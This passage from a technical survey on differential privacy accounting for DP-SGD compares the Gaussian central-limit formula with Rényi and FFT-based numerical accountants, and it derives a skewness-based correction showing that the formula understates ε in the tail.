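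This proves that the moments accountant's bound is loose. Bu and colleagues point out that the argument works for any finite T, as long as the comparison is with the exact trade-off function of the run. The formula, however, enters only through the limit. The theorems show that its δ falls below the moments accountant's once T is large enough, but not that it is at least as large as the exact δ for any particular T, which a privacy guarantee requires. The exact δ of a run can therefore lie above the formula's and below the moments accountant's without contradicting either theorem.

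This is easy to miss because the paper lists "closed-form privacy bounds" among its main results and describes lowering the noise as keeping the same (ε, δ) guarantee.

### The convergence check

Bu and colleagues checked numerically how close a finite run comes to the limit in one setting. They took the second row of the table, with σ = 1.1 and about 14,000 steps, and cut the run to 234 steps, the length of one epoch. To keep p√T the same, they raised p from 0.004 to about 0.033. They then computed the exact trade-off function before symmetrising, which is the 234-fold product of f_p, and plotted it with G_μ for μ = 0.57. The two curves were almost identical.

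This test is harder than the original run because it has fewer steps and a larger p, so it is good evidence that the formula describes the middle of the trade-off function well. It is weak evidence about ε, because at μ = 0.57 and δ = 10⁻⁵, ε depends on the attack with a false positive rate of about 7 × 10⁻⁶. On a plot whose axis runs from 0 to 1, that point is indistinguishable from the left edge, and an error several times as large as δ would not be visible.

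The check also omits the settings that strain the assumptions most. Bu and colleagues note that a small σ makes μ large and the exact product hard to compute, and they leave a complete study to future work. Four of their six MNIST rows, and the runs on all three other datasets, use σ = 0.7 or less.

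## Exact numerical accounting and the gap it reveals

The comparison by Bu and colleagues could not show whether the formula's lower ε was correct. Checking this requires upper and lower bounds on the true ε. Numerical accountants provide them by computing the distribution of the total privacy loss directly, without assuming that it is normal.

### Computing the distribution of the total loss

The calculation starts from the worst-case pair of distributions for one step, so its only inputs are p, σ and T. The running example uses p = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and T = 2,000.

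The first task is to find the distribution of the loss in one step. The loss log(1 − p + p·e^{(2x−1)/(2σ²)}) increases with the observed value x, so it is at most s exactly when x is at most

g(s) = σ² log((e^s − 1 + p)/p) + 1/2.

When the example is in the data, x comes from (1 − p) N(0, σ²) + p N(1, σ²). The probability that the loss is at most s is therefore

F(s) = (1 − p) Φ(g(s)/σ) + p Φ((g(s) − 1)/σ)

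for s above log(1 − p), and 0 for smaller s. Up to this point everything is exact.

The accountant then does four things:

1. It truncates the distribution, keeping only losses between −L and L.
2. It divides this interval into n cells of width h and moves all the probability in a cell, F(s + h/2) − F(s − h/2), to the cell's midpoint s. The result is a list of n probabilities.
3. It computes the distribution of the sum of T such losses.
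4. It reads off δ(ε) by adding up (1 − e^{ε−s}) times the probability of s, over all grid points s above ε. To get ε for a given δ, it searches for the ε at which this sum equals δ.

The third task takes the most computation. The probability that two steps have a total loss of s is a sum over all the ways to split s into two grid values, with each term the product of the two probabilities. Computing this sum for every s is a convolution, which takes about n² multiplications if done directly. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) quickly converts a list of n numbers into another list of n numbers, its Fourier transform. Convolving two lists amounts to multiplying their transforms entry by entry, so the accountant transforms the list once, raises each entry of the transform to the power T, and transforms back. For a given n, this takes about n log n operations, however large T is.

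The FFT treats the interval from −L to L as a circle, so a total loss slightly above L reappears slightly above −L, where it no longer counts towards δ. The interval has to be wide enough for this to be very rare.

### From privacy buckets to the Fourier accountant

Sebastian Meiser and Esfandiar Mohammadi started this line of work in 2018 with the privacy buckets algorithm, which sorts outputs by privacy loss into a finite number of buckets and composes the buckets. In *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT*, Antti Koskela, Joonas Jälkö and Antti Honkela then proposed the Fourier accountant, which does the convolutions with the FFT.

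A numerical answer is only useful as a guarantee if its error has a known limit. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT*, by Koskela and Honkela, gives a full error analysis. It begins with a simple way to bound the effect of the grid. If the accountant rounds every loss up to the next grid point, each possible total can only grow, and so can δ. If it rounds every loss down, δ can only shrink. The true δ lies between the two results, and the one from rounding up exceeds it by at most

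T · h · (probability that the total loss is at least ε).

The other error comes from treating the range of privacy losses as a circle. Koskela and Honkela bound it with the inequality behind the Rényi accountant, which is loose but sufficient here because the error is tiny. In the running example with L = 6, the bound is below 10⁻¹⁷. Adding it to the δ from rounding up gives a strict upper bound on the true δ.

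The upper bound on δ converges quickly as the grid becomes finer. For p = 0.02, σ = 2, T = 500 and ε = 1, it is 2.901 × 10⁻⁶ with 50,000 grid points, 2.852 × 10⁻⁶ with 100,000 and 2.847 × 10⁻⁶ with a million. Going to five million points changes only the seventh digit.

Long runs are harder to account for accurately because rounding always moves the loss in the same direction, and the errors of the T steps can add up to as much as T·h. Keeping the resulting error in ε below 0.1 requires a spacing h of 0.00005 over 2,000 steps and 0.000001 over 100,000 steps.

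### Letting the rounding errors cancel

Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz solved most of this problem with a small change. Their accountant moves each cell's probability to the midpoint, then shifts the whole grid by a constant so that the rounded loss has exactly the same mean as the truncated original. The rounding error of each step now has mean zero and lies between −h and h. Since the errors of different steps are independent, they mostly cancel. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent bounded variables, their total exceeds

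h√(2T log(2/η))

in absolute value with probability at most η. The error grows like √T instead of T, so the spacing can shrink like 1/√T instead of 1/T.

This translates directly into a statement about privacy. Suppose the computed total and the true total differ by more than some amount a with probability at most η. Then the true δ(ε) is at most the computed δ at ε − a, plus η, and at least the computed δ at ε + a, minus η. The user chooses a tolerance ε_error for ε and a tolerance δ_error for δ, and the spacing

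h = ε_error / √((T/2) · log(12/δ_error))

guarantees both, provided L is large enough:

δ̃(ε + ε_error) − δ_error ≤ δ(ε) ≤ δ̃(ε − ε_error) + δ_error,

where δ̃ is the computed profile.

Gopi and colleagues also prove that L need not grow with T. If the whole run satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, its total privacy loss exceeds ε + 2 in absolute value with probability at most 4δ/3. A rough upper bound on ε is therefore enough to choose L, and a Rényi accountant can supply one.

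For the running example with ε_error = 0.1 and δ_error = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula gives a grid spacing of h ≈ 0.0006, or about 19,000 points with L = 6. One-sided rounding would need a spacing about 13 times finer for the same worst-case drift, and about 90 times finer at 100,000 steps. When Gopi and colleagues compared their accountant with an earlier Fourier accountant at matched accuracy, the earlier one became unstable beyond 2,000 steps.

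Later accountants refine the same idea. One makes the grid finer as the composition proceeds, reducing the running time from roughly √T to a power of log T. Another, Connect-the-Dots, chooses the discrete distribution so that its privacy profile always lies on or above the true one. Gomez and colleagues recommend it as the best available and use it in their own calculations. A third, from the paper on characteristic functions, avoids the grid by integrating an explicit formula for the Fourier transform of the loss. The saddle-point accountant instead corrects the normal approximation.

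*Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) extends the method to a sampling scheme that assigns each example to randomly chosen steps. It also confirms the value of preserving the mean. One-sided rounding raises the expected loss by an amount proportional to the grid spacing, while the error of a mean-preserving scheme is proportional to the square of the spacing.

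*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) notes that many FFT-based accountants have open-source implementations. Google's accounting library includes both an FFT-based accountant and a Rényi accountant. In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, these give upper bounds on ε of 3 and 4.71, respectively, for the same run with σ = 0.4 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

### Why the result can serve as ground truth

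A numerical accountant is a fair benchmark for other methods because the worst-case pair for DP-SGD with Poisson sampling is exact, and the user can choose in advance how much error the rest of the calculation has.

Gopi and colleagues checked their proof and program for mistakes at p = 1, where the exact profile is known. They computed upper and lower bounds on ε for δ between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹, with ε_error set to 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. The exact curve lay between the bounds each time, and the bounds were 2ε_error apart, as expected from the theorem.

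This check omits sampling, so it does not test the skewed loss distribution that makes DP-SGD hard to analyze. But that distribution enters only through F(s), and the rest of the program treats every input the same way. In a second test, which includes sampling with p = 0.004 and σ = 0.8, Gopi and colleagues set their accountant and the older Fourier accountant to similar accuracy. The two gave matching bounds on δ at ε = 1.5 for up to 2,000 steps.

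Gomez and colleagues point out that when an auditor can choose the entire training dataset, even a pathological one, the lower bound on leakage from the auditor's attacks comes close to the computed profile. They therefore treat numerical accountants as exact up to floating-point precision.

Floating-point precision matters when δ is extremely small, far below the values used in practice. Standard double-precision numbers resolve differences of about 10⁻¹⁵, and errors build up over the grid. In a further test at p = 1, the bounds of Gopi and colleagues became meaningless below δ = 2 × 10⁻¹¹, and their program does not accept δ below 10⁻¹⁰.

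Numerical accountants give the exact ε for Poisson sampling when neighbours differ by one added or removed example, but with fixed-size batches their result is a valid upper bound that may not be exact. *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (Bok, 2026) studies fixed-size batches with neighbours that differ by replacing one record. In this setting, no single pair of datasets is the worst at every ε, so a numerical accountant has to combine two pairs into one that is at least as bad as both at every ε. A Rényi accountant needs a worst case for only one moment at a time. Bok finds a better Rényi bound for this setting, and for some choices of p, σ and T it gives a smaller ε than the numerical accountants do.

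### How far off the formula is

Gopi and colleagues plotted ε for up to 2,000 steps of DP-SGD with p = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷. They compared the Gaussian accountant and a Rényi accountant with the upper and lower bounds from their own accountant, using ε_error = 0.1 and δ_error = 10⁻¹⁰. The Rényi curve runs well above the bounds and the Gaussian curve well below them. They conclude that the Rényi accountant significantly overestimates the true ε and the Gaussian accountant significantly underestimates it.

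This comparison appears only as a plot, but the error at the last point, 2,000 steps, is easy to calculate. The formula gives μ = 0.087 and therefore ε = 0.39, whereas the Rényi accountant's inequality gives ε of about 2.2.

A simple attack shows that 0.39 cannot be right, without any numerical accountant. Measure everything in units of the clipping bound and suppose that the attacker looks at each step's output in the direction of the example's gradient. The attacker answers "present" if any of the 2,000 values exceeds 5. Without the example, each value comes from N(0, 0.64), and the probability that at least one exceeds 5 is 4.1 × 10⁻⁷. With the example, it is 9.8 × 10⁻⁷. A guarantee with δ = 10⁻⁷ must therefore satisfy

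9.8 × 10⁻⁷ ≤ e^ε · 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁷,

which requires ε to be at least 0.76. So the formula reports about half the true ε at most, and better attacks can only widen the gap.

The error persists in longer runs. The next table compares the formula's ε with the exact values from the first section for the run with T = 10,000, which has the same p and σ.

| δ | Exact ε | ε from the formula | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
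| 10⁻⁴ | 0.64 | 0.58 | −9% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.80 | 0.70 | −12% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.96 | 0.81 | −16% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.19 | 0.90 | −24% |

The formula underestimates ε at every δ, and the error grows as δ shrinks, because the true loss has a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The error looks larger in δ at a fixed ε. At ε = 0.90, the formula gives δ = 10⁻⁷, but the exact profile gives about 2 × 10⁻⁶, roughly twenty times as much.

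Opacus, a library for training PyTorch models with differential privacy, still offers a Gaussian accountant, but starting it triggers a warning that it is experimental and "can underestimate privacy expenditure", with a link to the paper by Gopi and colleagues. The documentation for TensorFlow's version, *gdp accountant*, is less direct, mentioning that the program uses the central limit theorem "to estimate" the privacy budget.

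### A milder comparison at higher noise

Koskela and Honkela judged the formula more favourably. They ran the TensorFlow Gaussian accountant on DP-SGD with σ = 2 and several combinations of p and T, and plotted its δ(ε) next to strict upper and lower bounds from the Fourier accountant. The first plot has T = 5,000, which they considered the closest to a realistic training run. They concluded that the formula is accurate for large numbers of identical steps and inaccurate for small numbers, and noted that training a neural network commonly takes tens of thousands of steps.

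The two papers' results are consistent because they use different amounts of noise. The variance of the likelihood ratio W, e^{1/σ²} − 1, is 0.28 at σ = 2 and 3.77 at σ = 0.8. The table above also shows that taking many steps does not by itself make the formula accurate. After 10,000 steps at σ = 0.8, the formula's ε is still 24% too low at δ = 10⁻⁷.

Even at σ = 2, the formula still overstates privacy. For the run with p = 0.02 and T = 500, the Fourier accountant converged to δ = 2.85 × 10⁻⁶ at ε = 1. The formula gives μ = 0.238 and δ = 1.15 × 10⁻⁶, so its δ is about 2.5 times too small. The error in ε is modest because δ falls steeply as ε rises. At δ = 2.85 × 10⁻⁶, the formula gives ε = 0.95 instead of 1.

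The Rényi accountant makes larger errors here, but it overestimates the privacy loss. Koskela and Honkela find that its δ is typically about ten times the Fourier accountant's. In two runs where σ falls gradually, one from 3 to 2 and the other from 3 to 2.5, the Fourier accountant allows about 1.5 times as many steps for the same guarantee. It allows these extra steps without the formula's risk of overstating privacy.

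### A case where the formula works

The formula does very well on the image classifier with σ = 9.4 and T = 2,000, for which Gomez and colleagues found a smallest valid μ of 1.57. The expected batch held 2¹⁴ = 16,384 of the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 dataset, so p = 0.32768, and the formula gives

μ = 0.32768 · √(2,000 · (e^{1/88.36} − 1)) ≈ 1.56.

This is less than 1% below the valid value. The sampling probability is large and p√T is almost 15, far above the small values Dong and colleagues had in mind, but the noise is so large that the privacy loss of a single step is already close to normally distributed.

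Gomez and colleagues also measured how well the Gaussian curve with the best valid μ fits the exact trade-off function. Their measure, called regret, is the smallest distance the exact curve must move both down and to the left so that no part of it lies above the Gaussian curve. For this run the regret is about 0.001. They repeated the calculation for many values of p and σ, with 400, 1,000 and 2,000 steps. More noise and more steps always improved the fit, while raising p sometimes improved it and sometimes worsened it. They conclude, as a rule of thumb, that the regret is below 0.01 if σ is at least 2 and T is at least 400.

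This rule of thumb does not establish when the formula is safe. The regret describes the fit of a μ that comes from a numerical accountant and is valid by construction, whereas the formula's μ may be too small. A regret of 0.01 is also an absolute difference in error rates, a thousand times larger than a δ of 10⁻⁵. The run with σ = 2, p = 0.02 and T = 500 satisfies the rule of thumb, but the formula's δ for it is too small by a factor of 2.5.

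## Why the Gaussian tail is too thin

A δ that is 2.5 or even twenty times too small is consistent with the central limit theorem, which limits the largest gap between two curves that run from 0 to 1. A gap that is tiny on that scale can be many times δ. The Gaussian approximation also consistently underestimates the tail, because a single step of DP-SGD occasionally produces a privacy loss that a normal distribution with the same variance would practically never reach.

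### A uniform error measured against δ

Besides the limit theorem, Dong and colleagues prove a version for finite runs. It has an error γ, which depends on the steps, such that the run's trade-off function f satisfies, for every false positive rate α between γ and 1 − γ,

G_μ(α + γ) − γ ≤ f(α) ≤ G_μ(α − γ) + γ.

The bound uses the same error γ along the whole trade-off curve, and it covers an attack with a false positive rate α of 10⁻⁵ only if γ is below 10⁻⁵.

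The size of γ comes from the Berry–Esseen theorem, which limits the error of the normal approximation after finitely many terms. Take T independent terms with the same distribution, and let ρ be the third absolute central moment of one term divided by the cube of its standard deviation. The probability that the sum exceeds any given level then differs from the normal value by at most

0.4748 ρ/√T.

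The constant is a proven upper bound. Van Dijk and Ertan (2026) use it for their numerical results in *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*.

For DP-SGD, the loss of one step is log(1 + u) with u = p(W − 1), which is close to u when u is small. The third absolute moment and the cube of the standard deviation then both contain the factor p³, which cancels in their ratio, so ρ is about E|W − 1|³/v^{3/2} with v = e^{1/σ²} − 1. At σ = 0.8, ρ is about 13.2, so the error bound for T = 10,000 steps is 0.4748 · 13.2/√10,000 ≈ 0.063.

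Alghamdi, Asoodeh and colleagues (2022), in *The Saddle-Point Accountant for Differential Privacy*, carry this bound over to δ. If Y is the total loss of the run with the person's example present, then

δ(ε) = ∫₀¹ Pr[Y > ε − log(1 − r)] dr.

δ is an average of tail probabilities, so if each is off by at most 0.063, δ is also off by at most 0.063. For a target of δ = 10⁻⁵, the error could be as large as about 6,300 times the target. This bound shrinks only like 1/√T, so bringing it down to 10⁻⁵ takes a run of about 4 × 10¹¹ steps.

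A more direct calculation, which approximates the two probabilities in δ(ε) = Q(Y > ε) − e^ε P(Y > ε) separately, is even less accurate. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Edgeworth Accountant* that the factor e^ε then multiplies the error in the second probability.

The Berry–Esseen bound is a worst case, and the actual error is smaller. Van Dijk and Ertan measured how much smaller for a related scheme, random allocation, which assigns each example to exactly one randomly chosen batch per epoch. The likelihood ratio of an epoch is then an average of the same lognormal variables W. For σ between 0.75 and 2, their bound on δ at ε = 0 was 10.7 to 19.9 times the exact value. Even if 0.063 is 20 times too large, the error is still about 300 times a δ of 10⁻⁵.

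More steps do not make the normal approximation accurate if ε also moves further above the mean loss. Alghamdi and colleagues consider an ε at least √(log T) standard deviations above the mean. As T grows, the ratio of the Berry–Esseen error to the δ from the normal approximation then increases without bound. For T = 10,000, √(log T) is 3.03, and the formula's ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ in the run with σ = 0.8 is already above that, at 3.5 standard deviations.

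The first demonstration of the theorem made the approximation look more accurate than it is for DP-SGD. It combined 10 steps of pure differential privacy, and for runs of this kind Dong and colleagues prove an error of order 1/T instead of 1/√T. The loss of such a step is nearly symmetric, while the loss of a DP-SGD step is far from symmetric. When the person is absent, the loss of a step in the demonstration is +0.32 with probability 0.42 and −0.32 with probability 0.58.

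### One step with a large loss

The normal distribution underestimates the probability of large losses in the run with p = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and T = 2,000. The formula gives the total loss a standard deviation of μ = 0.087. Let x again be the noisy gradient sum in the direction of the person's gradient, in units of the clipping bound. The next table gives the loss from a single observation x and the probability that at least one of the 2,000 steps reaches that x when the person's example is in the data. The last column gives the probability that the total loss reaches the same level if it is normally distributed.

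| x | Loss from this one step | Chance that some step reaches x | Share of these steps with the person in the batch | Chance under the normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.21 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 24% | 8 × 10⁻³ |
| 4.5 | 0.42 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 40% | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 0.76 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 58% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 5.5 | 1.24 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 75% | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |

Up to a loss of about 0.2, the normal approximation assigns more probability than single steps do, and the accumulation of many small losses dominates. At 0.42, a single step is thirty times as likely to produce the loss as the normal approximation predicts for the whole sum. A loss of 0.76 is almost nine standard deviations above the mean, so the normal approximation gives it almost no probability, but a single step produces it in one run out of a million. With δ = 10⁻⁷, such runs determine ε.

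Such a step usually occurs when the batch includes the person, which happens once in a thousand steps, and the noise also points in the same direction as the person's gradient. The gradient contributes 1, so the noise has to contribute 4, or five standard deviations, to reach x = 5. Noise can also reach x = 5 without the person, but that takes more than six standard deviations.

The loss grows quickly once the attacker has reason to believe that the person was in this particular batch. Since W grows exponentially in x, the product pW passes 1 at

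x = ½ + σ² log(1/p),

which is 4.92 here. Well below this point, the low sampling probability outweighs the evidence and the loss stays close to 0. Well above it, the loss increases by about 1/σ² for each unit of x, almost as fast as it would without sampling.

The loss of one step cannot fall below log(1 − p) = −0.001. Most steps therefore have a very small negative loss, while a rare step has a large positive one. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance spreads that variance equally on both sides of the mean.

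### The skewness of one step

Skewness measures this lopsidedness. It is the third central moment divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and it is 0 for a normal distribution. For small u it follows from the moments of W. When the person is absent, W is lognormal, and the rule that gave its mean and variance gives every other moment too:

E[W^k] = e^{k(k−1)/(2σ²)}.

The third moment is therefore e^{3/σ²}. Expanding the cube,

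E[(W − 1)³] = e^{3/σ²} − 3e^{1/σ²} + 2.

Dividing by v^{3/2} gives the skewness of one step,

(e^{3/σ²} − 3e^{1/σ²} + 2)/(e^{1/σ²} − 1)^{3/2} = (v + 3)√v.

The sampling probability p cancels again, so lowering it makes the losses smaller but, to leading order, does not make their distribution any closer to normal. Only σ and the number of steps T affect that. The third central moment of the total loss over T steps is T times that of one step, while the cube of the standard deviation grows like T^{3/2}, so the skewness of the total is the one-step skewness divided by √T.

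| σ | Skewness of one step | Skewness after 10,000 steps | Steps needed for a skewness of 0.1 | Steps with x ≥ 3 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.02 | 310 | 670 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 0.06 | 3,800 | 13.5 |
| 0.8 | 13.1 | 0.13 | 17,000 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 25.1 | 0.25 | 63,000 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 414 | 4.1 | 17 million | 0.00001 |

The number of steps needed rises by a factor of more than 50,000 as σ falls from 2 to 0.5, and the last column shows why. Multiplying the density of N(0, σ²) by W³ shifts its centre from 0 to 3, so half of E[W³] comes from draws with x ≥ 3. At σ = 2, a run of 10,000 steps contains hundreds of these draws, and their contributions average out. At σ = 0.8, a run of the same length contains about one on average, so half of the third moment comes from draws that some runs contain and others do not.

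The value for σ = 0.5 is far above the actual skewness of the loss because u is no longer small at that noise level. With p = 256/60,000, an observation of x = 3 gives u = 94 but a loss of only log(95), about 4.6.

Even a skewness of 0.1 matters in the far tail. A standard correction to the quantiles of a nearly normal distribution, the Cornish–Fisher expansion, makes this easy to see. In the form given by Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Sharp Composition Bounds for Gaussian Differential Privacy via Edgeworth Expansion*, its first term replaces the normal quantile z by

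z + skewness · (z² − 1)/6.

With a skewness of 0.1, the median moves by only 0.017 standard deviations, but the level exceeded with probability 10⁻⁵ moves from 4.26 to 4.55 standard deviations above the mean. A normal variable exceeds 4.55 with probability 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, so the normal approximation gives this part of the tail only about a quarter of its true probability. Because the shift is proportional to z² − 1, the two distributions can agree closely in the middle and still disagree in the tail, where δ is small.

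Zheng and colleagues give a similar warning about their own, more accurate expansion. They show that its error shrinks like T^{−3/2}, but only for false positive rates bounded away from 0 and 1.

### From skewness to an error in ε

The same third moment gives an estimate of how much the formula understates ε. Suppose first that the person is absent. The expectation of e^{tY} over one step is the expectation of (1 + u)^t, and

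(1 + u)^t = 1 + tu + t(t − 1)u²/2 + t(t − 1)(t − 2)u³/6 + …

The average of u is 0 and the average of u² is p²v. The average of u³ is p³vR, where

R = (e^{3/σ²} − 3e^{1/σ²} + 2)/(e^{1/σ²} − 1) = v(v + 3).

Taking logarithms, adding up T steps and substituting μ² = Tp²v gives

log E[e^{tY}] ≈ μ² t(t − 1)/2 + μ² pR t(t − 1)(t − 2)/6.

The first term on the right is exactly what a normal distribution with mean −μ²/2 and variance μ² gives, so it reproduces the formula. The second term is the leading correction.

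This correction changes the average of any function h(Y) by approximately

(μ² pR/6) · E[h‴(Y) − 3h″(Y) + 2h′(Y)],

where the expectation is over the normal distribution. To see why, take h(Y) = e^{tY}. Each derivative multiplies this function by t, and t³ − 3t² + 2t equals t(t − 1)(t − 2).

To obtain δ, choose h(Y) = (e^Y − e^ε)₊, whose average without the person is δ(ε). For Y above ε, the difference h′ − h is the constant e^ε, and below ε it is 0. Call this step function k. The bracket then equals k″ − 2k′, and since k changes only at ε, its expectation depends only on the normal density and its slope at that point. Working this out gives

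Δδ = (pR/6)(z − μ)φ(z), with z = (ε − μ²/2)/μ.

Here φ is the standard normal density, and z is the number of standard deviations by which ε exceeds the mean loss when the person is present.

The last step converts the error in δ into an error in ε. Raising ε lowers the formula's δ at the rate e^ε P(Y > ε), which equals φ(z) · m(z + μ). The function m(y) = (1 − Φ(y))/φ(y) is the Mills ratio, and for large y it is close to 1/y. To restore the original δ, ε has to rise by

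Δε = (pR/6)(z − μ)/m(z + μ) ≈ (pR/6)(z² − μ²).

Replacing m(y) with 1/y lowers the result by about 5% at y = 4. This expression for Δε is our own leading-order estimate, not a published result.

The estimate is positive when z exceeds μ, or equivalently when ε exceeds 3μ²/2. For μ = 1 that threshold is ε = 1.5, well below the 4.4 that the formula gives at δ = 10⁻⁵. The formula therefore understates ε in the tail and slightly overstates the leakage in the middle of the curve. The number of steps enters only through z and μ.

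Swapping the two datasets reverses the sign of Δδ. If the attacker looks for evidence that the person is absent, the large losses are in the other tail, and the same calculation gives Δδ = −(pR/6)(z + 2μ)φ(z). The formula then overstates the loss at every ε ≥ 0. Because the guarantee has to hold in both orders, the order in which the formula understates the loss determines the guarantee. Alghamdi and colleagues prove that the order with the person present always gives the larger δ for a single step, which is consistent with the conjecture of Lebeda and colleagues for whole runs.

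### Why the plotted curves looked identical

The expression for Δδ also gives an estimate of the error in the 234-step convergence check by Bu and colleagues, where σ = 1.1, p ≈ 0.033 and pR/6 is 0.03. For any ε ≥ 0, the estimated error in δ is at most about 0.01, which is too small to notice on their plot. But at ε = 2.32, where the formula gives δ = 10⁻⁵, the estimated error is 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the formula gives a δ that is too small by a factor of about four.

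Zheng and colleagues compared the formula with a direct numerical calculation for up to 500 steps, with σ = 1 and p = 0.5/T^{1/4}, and found a gap visible in the plot. The gap was still large at 500 steps, where p is 0.106, pR/6 is 0.14, and the estimated error in the middle of the curve is almost 0.2. The theorem does not apply to this experiment, as they note, because p√T grows without limit. So they also ran the case in which p√T stays constant, and their expansion still outperformed the formula.

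### A check by hand

The run with σ = 2, p = 0.02 and T = 500 is a good test because the Fourier accountant of Koskela and Honkela gave δ = 2.85 × 10⁻⁶ at exactly ε = 1. The calculation takes a few lines:

- v = e^{0.25} − 1 = 0.284, so R = 0.284 · 3.284 = 0.933 and pR/6 = 0.00311.
- μ = 0.02 · √(500 · 0.284) = 0.238.
- At δ = 2.85 × 10⁻⁶ the formula gives ε = 0.951, so z = (0.951 − 0.028)/0.238 = 3.87.
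- Δε = 0.00311 · (3.87² − 0.238²) = 0.046.

The corrected value is 0.951 + 0.046 = 0.997, and the exact value is 1. Using the Mills ratio instead of 1/y gives 1.000.

The correction is less accurate for δ than for ε. At ε = 1 the formula gives δ = 1.15 × 10⁻⁶ and the correction adds 1.17 × 10⁻⁶, for a total of 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 2.85 × 10⁻⁶. A first-order estimate cannot be precise when the correction is as large as the quantity it corrects. The same error is only 5% when expressed in ε.

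For the two training runs of Bu and colleagues with the most noise, the estimate is close to the result of their formula. It raises ε from 0.83 to 0.86 at σ = 1.3 and from 2.32 to 2.37 at σ = 1.1. The moments accountant gave 1.19 and 3.01 for these runs, so most of the reduction in ε that Bu and colleagues reported for them is real.

### Where the estimate fails

The run with σ = 0.8, p = 0.001 and T = 10,000 is harder. Its pR/6 is 0.0043.

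| δ | ε from the formula | ε with the correction | Exact ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.19 |

The correction has the right sign and closes about 60% of the gap at δ = 10⁻⁴, but only about 30% at δ = 10⁻⁷. The rest of the gap comes from the fourth and higher moments, which the estimate leaves out.

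Comparing the next term of the expansion with the last one kept shows how much these moments matter. The next term is T · E[u⁴] · t(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3)/24, and its ratio to the third-order term is

(t − 3) · E[u⁴]/(4E[u³]).

The relevant t is z/μ + 1, because weighting the normal distribution by e^{tY} then moves its centre to ε, where the tail probability comes from. The ratio is 0.2 for the run with σ = 2 and 0.5 for the run with σ = 0.8 and T = 10,000 at δ = 10⁻⁵. For the shorter run with T = 2,000 at δ = 10⁻⁷ it is 1.5, so the terms increase and the expansion is useless.

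A small μ makes the ratio large by raising t, because an ε many times larger than μ lies far outside the range where the total loss is approximately normal. In the run with T = 2,000, the formula gives ε = 0.39 and the correction raises it to 0.47, but the simple attack on single steps gives a lower bound of 0.76. The tail of this run consists of single large losses, which a small adjustment to a normal distribution cannot reproduce.

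E[u⁴]/E[u³] grows roughly like p·e^{3/σ²}, so it rises as σ shrinks. The factor e^{3/σ²} is 2 at σ = 2, 109 at σ = 0.8 and about 160,000 at σ = 0.5. For the run of Bu and colleagues with σ = 0.7, the estimate adds 0.64 to the formula's ε of 5.07, but the ratio is 0.7, so this figure indicates at best the size of the error. For their run with σ = 0.5, z is 4.1 and μ is 4.8, so the estimate changes sign and would lower ε from 31 to 18. There is no reason to trust the size or the sign of that change, because p·e^{3/σ²} is about 700.

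## What longer training does to the error

Gopi and colleagues write that the Gaussian approximation gets better as the number of steps grows, but that it can significantly underreport ε. Together, these statements do not mean that the formula increasingly overstates privacy as training gets longer.

Whether the error grows with T depends on whether the longer run keeps the same batch size and noise, uses smaller batches, or adds noise to stay within a fixed privacy budget. The next table starts from the run with σ = 2, p = 0.02 and T = 500, for which the third-moment correction agreed with the Fourier accountant, and extends it to 5,000 steps in four ways. The shortfall is the estimated amount by which the formula's ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ is below the true value.

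| Run | p | σ | ε from the formula | Estimated shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, T = 500 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.042 (4.8%) |
| T = 5,000, same p and σ | 0.02 | 2 | 3.16 | 0.046 (1.4%) |
| T = 5,000, same p√T and σ | 0.0063 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.013 (1.5%) |
| T = 5,000, same epochs and σ | 0.002 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.0036 (1.4%) |
| T = 5,000, same p, noise raised to keep ε | 0.02 | 5.98 | 0.88 | 0.0039 (0.4%) |

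The relative error falls in all four cases. While μ is small, this error is roughly the skewness of the total loss times z/6, and to leading order that skewness depends only on σ and T. Training for ten times as many steps therefore cuts the relative error by a factor of about √10, however the batch size changes, and adding noise cuts it further. The four cases differ more in their absolute errors and in their behavior at very large T and, most of all, at small σ.

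### Same batches, same noise

Most people who train for longer simply continue the run, which leaves p and σ unchanged. Then μ grows like √T and leaves any range in which the limit theorem applies. For the same example:

| T | μ | ε from the formula | Estimated shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.042 |
| 5,000 | 0.75 | 3.16 | 0.046 |
| 50,000 | 2.38 | 12.4 | 0.034 |
| 500,000 | 7.54 | 59.8 | −0.12 |

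Over the first hundredfold increase in T, ε grows fourteenfold while the absolute gap barely changes. With less noise, the gap is much larger but the trend is similar. At σ = 0.8, p = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁷, the formula gives at most about half the true ε after 2,000 steps and about three quarters of it after 10,000. Both of Gopi and colleagues' statements hold for this run, because one describes the trend and the other describes the size of the error at 2,000 steps.

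The shortfall changes sign in the last row because it is proportional to z² − μ², where z is the number of standard deviations by which ε exceeds the mean loss. At δ = 10⁻⁵, z stays near 4 while μ keeps growing. In this example, the two are equal at about 150,000 steps, where ε is about 25, and after that the formula overstates the privacy loss.

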